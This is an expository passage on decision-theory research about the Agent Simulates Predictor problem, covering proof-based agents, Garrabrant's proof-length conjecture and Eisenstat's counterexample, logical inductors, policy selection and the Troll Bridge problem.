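Both of LaVictoire's cases rely on a lemma about programs that return 1 or 2. If ZFC has a short proof that such a program finishes within N steps, then ZFC also has a short proof that the program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it returns 1. If PA proves that the program returns 1, then it does, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. Conversely, if the program returns 1, PA can prove this by tracing the program's run. That trace may be very long, but ZFC only has to prove that it exists, which takes only about log N steps.

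In both cases the agent looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof, or both boxes if it finds none. The predictor looks for a proof of either choice. It fills the opaque box if it proves that the agent will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it proves that the agent will take both or finds no proof.

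Suppose first that the predictor searches all proofs in PA, and the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to length N. By the lemma, ZFC proves that the agent one-boxes exactly when PA proves that it does, so ZFC proves that the predictor's answer will match the agent's choice. One-boxing therefore provably yields $1,000,000, and two-boxing $1,000. The agent can't find a proof of anything better. If it found a proof that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, for example, it would two-box and get $1,000, and ZFC would be inconsistent. So the agent takes one box. Its run is finite, so PA proves that it one-boxes, the opaque box is full, and the agent gets $1,000,000.

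In the reverse case, the predictor searches proofs in ZFC up to length N, and the agent searches all proofs in PA. The lemma now applies to the predictor, so ZFC proves that PA can prove which action the predictor takes. If the predictor fills the opaque box, PA proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, and the agent takes both boxes. If the predictor leaves it empty, PA proves that two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields $0. PA can't prove a higher payoff for either action, because the agent would act on that proof and make its conclusion false, and PA is sound. The agent therefore takes both boxes in either case. ZFC has a short proof of this, which the predictor finds, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

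The agent that gets the million has both stronger axioms and a more limited search, so LaVictoire's result doesn't show that computing power alone makes the difference. It does show that proving what the prediction is hurts the unsuccessful agent, because its choice then appears to make no difference to the prediction. The successful agent proves that the prediction will match its choice, without first learning what the prediction is.

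The unsuccessful agent's proof system can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent, so one could argue that the agent is right to take both boxes. A commenter on LaVictoire's post raised this point but still found the result worrying. The agent proves that one-boxing yields $0 and does not prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. Since the premise that the agent one-boxes is false, one might have expected it to prove both statements or neither.

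### Nesov's rock

Nesov had denied in 2010 that ASP was a problem for UDT. He argued that if the prediction doesn't depend on the agent's decision, the predictor might as well be a rock with "two-boxing" written on it, and the agent should take both boxes. The agent loses only because the person who wrote the problem chose a rock with "two-boxing" written on it instead of "one-boxing". By the same reasoning, the human in the demand game is equivalent to a rock with "$9" written on it.

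Drescher agreed that the prediction doesn't depend on the decision in UDT's sense of "depend", but he questioned whether that is the right sense to use, which applying UDT couldn't settle. Slepnev sided with Drescher, because a human can win in this situation and UDT can't. Nesov answered that the human and the UDT agent face two unrelated problems, which only the storyteller has put side by side, and that an agent has to start from the world it is in and work out what its decision affects there.

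Dai answered Nesov in 2023 that the predictor is unlike a rock because it reaches its prediction by reasoning about the agent. It reasons that the agent runs UDT1.1, which is not updateless about logical facts, so with enough computing power the agent will inevitably simulate the predictor, update on the result, and then prefer to take both boxes whatever the result is. The human demands $9 on the same grounds. Someone replied that they preferred a version of ASP in which the agent can choose whether to simulate the predictor and what to do with the result.

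Dai's answer shows that the prediction depends on the agent's code. It doesn't explain how an agent that has already calculated the prediction could still treat it as unsettled, and for that agent Nesov's description seems accurate. But a programmer still writing the agent can choose between a program that gets $1,000,000 and one that gets $1,000. UDT's developers used this programmer's view to justify one-boxing in the original Newcomb's problem, so they can't easily dismiss it here.

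### Whether the problem is fair

Defenders of theories that one-box set aside some problems as unfair, such as one that fines every agent unless it chooses the alphabetically first option because it is alphabetically first. Their test of fairness is close to Fallenstein's condition for modal UDT, that only the agent's choice matters and not how it decides. Newcomb's problem is fair by this test if the predictor responds only to the agent's final choice. In 2019 Chris Leong asked on LessWrong whether ASP is fair too, since its predictor can follow only agents with simple enough algorithms.

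Slepnev's model suggests that the payoff in ASP doesn't depend only on the agent's choice. A program that returns 1 immediately gets the million, but a program that returns 1 after a calculation too complicated for the predictor gets nothing, although both take one box. Slepnev replied to Leong that ASP didn't seem fair in spirit. It fitted none of the three classes of fair problems that Slepnev had defined: single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. None of these covers ordinary programs without oracles, and Slepnev left open whether a better class exists.

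Another answer made ASP look fair by repeating it. In a long series of ASP problems, the agent and the predictor have more computing power each time and can simulate all the earlier rounds. The predictor is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns from patterns in them. If the agent keeps one-boxing, the predictor eventually learns to predict this, whatever the agent's source code looks like, so only the agent's policy matters. The agent then has an ordinary reason to one-box, because its choice affects its reputation in later rounds. But Drescher's agent plays only once, and an agent that cares little enough about the future would two-box even in the series.

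Dai called a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and thought that ASP captures something about bargaining, as the demand game shows. Leong replied that the real world can be unfair too, and suspected that a theory that did well on ASP would do badly elsewhere. Dai disagreed, and argued that if one theory handles problems like ASP and another handles the rest, a third can identify which kind of problem it faces and apply the right one. Leong was by then drafting a post that took much the same approach. But in ASP the predictor must predict what this combined theory will do, so the step that identifies the problem must be simple enough for a weak predictor to follow.

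## Attempted repairs and the turn to logical counterfactuals

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent loses because it works out the prediction before it chooses. Nesov suggested to Slepnev that the agent might choose quickly, using only a small part of its computing power, so that a weak predictor could follow its reasoning. Slepnev thought this might someday solve the problem but didn't know how to formalize it. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) sketched a way to formalize it with a variant of the chicken rule.

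### Keeping the prediction open

Nesov wanted to treat the prediction the way the chicken rule treats the agent's own action. The agent should be able to prove that if it one-boxes, the predictor expects one-boxing, but it should be unable to prove outright that the predictor expects one-boxing.

In the proposal, the predictor uses its limited time to look for a proof that the agent one-boxes, and fills the opaque box if and only if it finds one. The agent first runs its own proof system for M steps, and takes both boxes if it proves that the predictor expects one-boxing. But the predictor expects one-boxing only if it has proved it, so taking both boxes would make a proved statement false. If both proof systems are sound, this can't happen, so the agent doesn't prove within M steps that the box is full. It can then look for the conditional proof and take one box.

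Dai objected that if the predictor does expect one-boxing, the agent can prove this by simulating the predictor. The proof is about as long as the predictor's run, so an agent that searches all proofs up to a larger length must find it. Nesov replied that M is very small compared with what the agent could do, so the agent finds the conditional proof early, acts on it, and stops before simulating the predictor. Stopping early might also keep the agent's reasoning short enough for the predictor to follow.

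Dai also asked how the agent could know which parts of the world are opponents whose choices it should keep open. Nesov suggested that it might keep open every fact it can, as long as the fact remains predictable given the agent's own action. Perhaps this is what it means to control something.

The reply to Dai's first objection works only if the conditional proof is much shorter than the simulation. Nesov didn't show that it is, and said that proving the agent and the predictor both settle on one-boxing was an open problem.

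### The question behind the separate fixes

The chicken rule and Nesov's proposal each deal with one way a proof search can go wrong. But the agents in the 5-and-10 problem and in Agent Simulates Predictor both fail because they lack a reliable way to tell what would have happened if they had acted differently.

In two 2015 papers for MIRI, Soares and Fallenstein focused on how to define a procedure that takes a full description of a decision problem and identifies the best available decision. Nobody could run such a procedure, but defining it would show that we understand what a good decision is. The difficulty is easiest to see when a deterministic program makes a choice in a deterministic world. The program will return exactly one action, but the definition has to specify what would happen if it returned another. Claims of this kind are called logical counterfactuals, because their premises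 contradict facts that follow from the program's code.

Causal decision theory changes the agent's action and holds everything before it fixed, including the prediction in Newcomb's problem. One alternative is to change the output of the agent's whole computation, wherever it occurs. This requires specifying which other parts of the world depend on that computation, and nobody had a general method for doing so. A proof search can find these dependencies without having them specified in advance, but it can also find spurious ones.

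### Garrabrant's conjecture about short proofs

At a MIRI workshop in May 2015, Scott Garrabrant proposed a way to tell the two apart. He conjectured that if the shortest proof of "X implies Y" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "X implies not-Y", then Y is a genuine counterfactual consequence of X.

The conjecture fits Newcomb's problem well, since the intended theorems usually have much shorter proofs than the spurious ones. Garrabrant deliberately left "much shorter" and "genuine" undefined. Most people at the workshop thought the idea had to be wrong, and when they failed to find a counterexample, they began calling it the "Trolljecture".

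Sam Eisenstat found one. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents it as a short program:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10 if PA is consistent else 0
    else:
        return 5

def A():
    if PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=10":
        return 1
    else:
        return 2
```

PA is consistent, so one would expect action 1 to pay 10. But PA proves that it pays 0. In slightly simplified form, the argument inside PA goes like this:

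1. Suppose A()=1.
2. By A's code, its proof search succeeded, so PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=10".
3. PA can also prove that this search succeeds, so PA proves "A()=1".
4. PA therefore proves "U()=10". By U's code, that amounts to proving that PA is consistent.
5. Only an inconsistent PA can prove its own consistency. So PA is inconsistent, and U()=0.

PA does not prove that action 1 yields 10. If it did, the agent would take action 1, and the argument above would show that PA is inconsistent. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. Garrabrant's conjecture implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have received 0 and PA would have been inconsistent.

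The two proof lengths can be compared only if PA proves both conditionals, which it does once A's search is limited to proofs of length n. The proof that action 1 yields 0 is still short, growing only with the logarithm of n. PA can now also prove that action 1 yields 10, by a proof that traces A's computation and shows that A takes action 2. But this proof must be longer than n, since otherwise A would have found it and taken action 1. The much shorter proof therefore gives the wrong answer.

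The mistake is in step 2, where we infer from the agent's action that its search succeeded. The search causes the action, so we are reasoning from effect to cause. This is valid logic, but it isn't how we normally work out what would happen if someone acted differently. If someone moved a barometer's needle by hand, we wouldn't conclude that the air pressure had changed. In causal models, a standard way to block such inferences is to cut the links between the action and its causes. Eisenstat's example shows that we don't yet have anything like this for logic.

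Forbidding all backward reasoning would go too far, though. A commenter in these discussions pointed out that an agent needs some of it to recognize algorithms related to its own. In Newcomb's problem, the agent has to reason from "I one-box" to "the program I run returns one-boxing" before it can conclude anything about the predictor.

Eisenstat also considered whether the answer 0 might be right relative to PA, since PA cannot prove its own consistency. But that would make the payoff of action 1 uncertain. Instead, the less plausible answer is treated as certain, as if the agent could make arithmetic inconsistent by choosing action 1.

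*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* describes an attempt to save the conjecture by adding the facts we want to hold fixed. It takes as axioms both that PA is consistent and that A()=1. These can't both be true, so together they imply every statement, but some statements have shorter proofs than others. U()=10 can be proved from U's code alone, while proving U()=0 requires the theorem that PA can't prove its own consistency, so the shorter proof now gives the right answer. Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too.

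### From proofs to probabilities

Other researchers returned to Dai's original idea of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. One example is Alex Mennen's *An Approach to the Agent Simulates Predictor Problem*, which MIRI (2016) listed among new work in its May newsletter. Mennen's agent gets these probabilities from a "logical uncertainty engine". The agent compares its expected utility conditional on each action and chooses soon enough for the predictor to simulate the choice. Mennen wanted the simplest algorithm that would behave correctly for good reasons. The agent was meant to one-box even if the predictor used stronger axioms than its own, as long as the agent thought those axioms were probably consistent.

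A reader doubted that it would. Suppose the agent is confident that it will one-box and considers what would happen if it took both boxes. A predictor with consistent axioms would not then have proved that the agent one-boxes, so two-boxing might seem to be evidence that the axioms are inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that the agent one-boxes, so the opaque box could be full and two-boxing could look better than one-boxing. This is another spurious counterfactual, but it arises from the agent's probabilities rather than from proofs.

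Mennen had no proof that the algorithm avoids this, and came to take the problem more seriously. The algorithm seemed to behave reasonably only if the agent didn't trust itself too much, and such limited trust would be disastrous for an agent that has to plan a series of decisions. The conditional expectations needed to be replaced with something more like counterfactuals, but Mennen didn't know what.

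Later in 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, an algorithm for computing the probabilities. A logical inductor works like a betting market. Simple programs trade contracts that pay $1 if a given mathematical statement is true, and the price of a contract is the inductor's probability for that statement. A separate process keeps proving theorems. The inductor sets its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If a trader can exploit a pattern in the theorems, the prices soon adjust to it, often long before the statements involved are proved.

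An inductor can estimate how much utility an agent would get if it took a given action. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant described two reasons why this isn't enough. The first is a version of the 5-and-10 problem. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's money and bets that taking 10 would have a terrible result. The bet is canceled if the agent takes 5. The resulting market price leads the agent to take 5, so the trader gets its money back and can make the same bet the next time.

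The usual fix, called exploration, is to have the agent occasionally take a random action, so that bad bets about untaken actions eventually lose money. Exploration plays much the same role as the chicken rule, but it teaches the agent only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Suppose the agent gets a small reward for taking 10 and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take 5, and the predictor knows only what the agent knows. The predictor can't foresee the random choices, so they never affect the prediction. Whatever the predictor expects, taking 10 looks slightly better. The agent learns to take 10 nearly every time and misses the larger reward.

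The second obstacle is that a logical inductor can't set aside what it has computed. In Garrabrant's example, the agent knows a secret bit that the predictor doesn't. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor expects that it would have taken 5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take 10 when the bit is 1 and 5 when it is 0. But an agent that sees a 0 has nothing to gain from the prediction, so it takes 10, and the predictor knows this. Poker players face the same problem when they have to bluff with some weak hands.

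UDT handles such cases if the agent learns the bit by observation, but an agent that learns it by computation would need to go back to the probabilities it had before the computation. An agent that could choose using those earlier probabilities would be logically updateless. A logical inductor has no fixed set of starting beliefs to go back to. Benson-Tilsen's *Index of some decision theory posts* lists a failed attempt to build a logically updateless agent from inductors. The index also lists the open problem of finding an easily computed set of initial beliefs about logical facts that works well once the results of computations come in.

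### Letting an earlier stage choose

An agent can get some of the benefits of being logically updateless by using an inductor that has run only briefly. *Predictable Exploration* outlined this idea in October 2017, and Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* developed it that December.

The agent makes its decision in two stages. It first runs the inductor for f(n) steps, where f(n) is much smaller than n, for example log n. It uses the resulting probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for the full n steps, and the policy determines how to act on what it has learned. In symbols,

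p* = argmax E_f(n)(U | policy = p), and A(n) = p*(P_n).

Here E_f(n) is the expectation after the short run, and the maximum is over a set of possible policies p. P_n is the inductor's state after the full run, and A(n) is the resulting action. The agent occasionally explores by choosing a random policy. A predictor that runs longer than the first stage can predict this exploration, so the agent learns what happens when it follows a policy predictably.

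In Agent Simulates Predictor, suppose the predictor can run for longer than the first stage but not for the full n steps. During the first stage, the agent doesn't yet know the prediction, but it has learned that predictors of this kind are usually right. A policy of one-boxing therefore seems worth about $1,000,000 and two-boxing about $1,000, so the agent chooses to one-box. The predictor can repeat the first stage and see this choice, so it fills the opaque box. By the end of the second stage, the agent can calculate that the box is full, but it still follows its policy and takes one box.

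If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will one-box, the agent can one-box with a probability just above 95% and collect the extra $1,000 the rest of the time. This adds slightly less than $50 to its average payoff.

This lets the agent in a sense "stop thinking", which Slepnev's program could not do, and the agent can still use all of its computing power on other problems. The method also works for counterfactual mugging when the coin toss is replaced by a mathematical fact, such as a distant digit of pi. If the digit is too hard to compute in the first stage, the agent chooses to pay, and it sticks to that policy after learning that it has lost.

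### Why a proof-based agent can't do the same

A comment under *Predictable Exploration* explains why a proof-based agent probably can't also choose its policy with a short search and follow it after a longer one. Suppose the agent reasons in PA and the predictor reasons in PA with an added axiom that PA is consistent. An agent built to stop after a very short search does well because it can prove that if it one-boxes, the predictor will find a proof of this, and it finds no proof of anything better than $1,000,000.

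A problem arises if the agent has to decide for itself whether to stop. It must stop early enough for the predictor to prove what it does. But it must also search long enough to know that the predictor makes no mistakes, because otherwise it can't rule out getting the money from both boxes by continuing. To know this, it has to check the predictor's reasoning, and by then the predictor can no longer follow the agent's. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length makes it very unlikely that both conditions ever hold at once. Nesov's proposal seems to need a similar stopping point.

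A logical inductor can come to trust the predictor's axioms because they have been right before, without having to verify them. It probably starts to trust the predictor before it has calculated the prediction.

### The price of choosing early

Demski called policy selection a "dirty trick" that solves many problems without explaining them. Its success depends on f, which sets the length of the first stage. If that stage is too short, the inductor's beliefs are still chaotic and the agent may choose an absurd policy. If it is too long, the agent learns the facts it was supposed to ignore. The results hold only in the long run, and with a slower-growing f the agent can ignore easier facts but takes longer to reach sensible policies.

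Richard Ngo asked whether an even earlier stage could choose how to use the others. Martín Soto answered that this adds protection but leaves the earliest stage in charge of more, so the trade-off between knowing too little and knowing too much remains. Soto thought no general method could remove this trade-off, since one would already have to know which facts to learn and which to ignore. Demski preferred to look for a way to respect human intuitions about this.

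Paul Christiano asked how policy selection differed from UDT2, an idea of Dai's that *Timeline of decision theory* traces to a 2011 email to the mailing list. Demski didn't expect policy selection to solve anything that UDT2 would not, but unlike UDT2, it had a precise definition.

One problem defeats policy selection however slowly f grows. In Troll Bridge, which Demski credits mainly to Eisenstat, an agent can stay where it is and get 5, or cross a bridge and get 10. But a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses only because it is exploring, and the agent then gets 0. An agent with sensible beliefs should simply cross. Demski sketched an argument that it won't:

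1. Suppose the first stage has found a proof that crossing yields 0.
2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway. With that proof in hand, it would not have chosen to cross, so it must be exploring.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing yields 0.
4. So if there is a proof that crossing yields 0, then crossing does yield 0. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

Once the first stage finds this proof, the agent crosses only when it explores, and the bridge blows up every time, which seems to confirm the agent's belief. Like Eisenstat's counterexample, step 2 relies on inferring from the act of crossing what must have caused it. Shortening the first stage only makes the agent find the proof later.

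Christiano didn't believe the argument and suggested checking what happens if a trader with 90% of the market's money wants to cross. Demski expected that trader to lose everything as soon as the inductor proved that crossing was bad, but agreed that the proof needed a more careful check.

By September 2023, Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. Dai's list of unsolved problems from that month includes how to define logical counterfactuals, whether the definitions lead to reasonable decisions, and 2TDT-1CDT, which Slepnev had listed in 2010. It also includes how to make logical updatelessness work when several agents each want to commit first. In the $10 demand game, for example, two players who both let a very early stage of their reasoning choose might each commit to demanding $9 before learning that the other has done the same.
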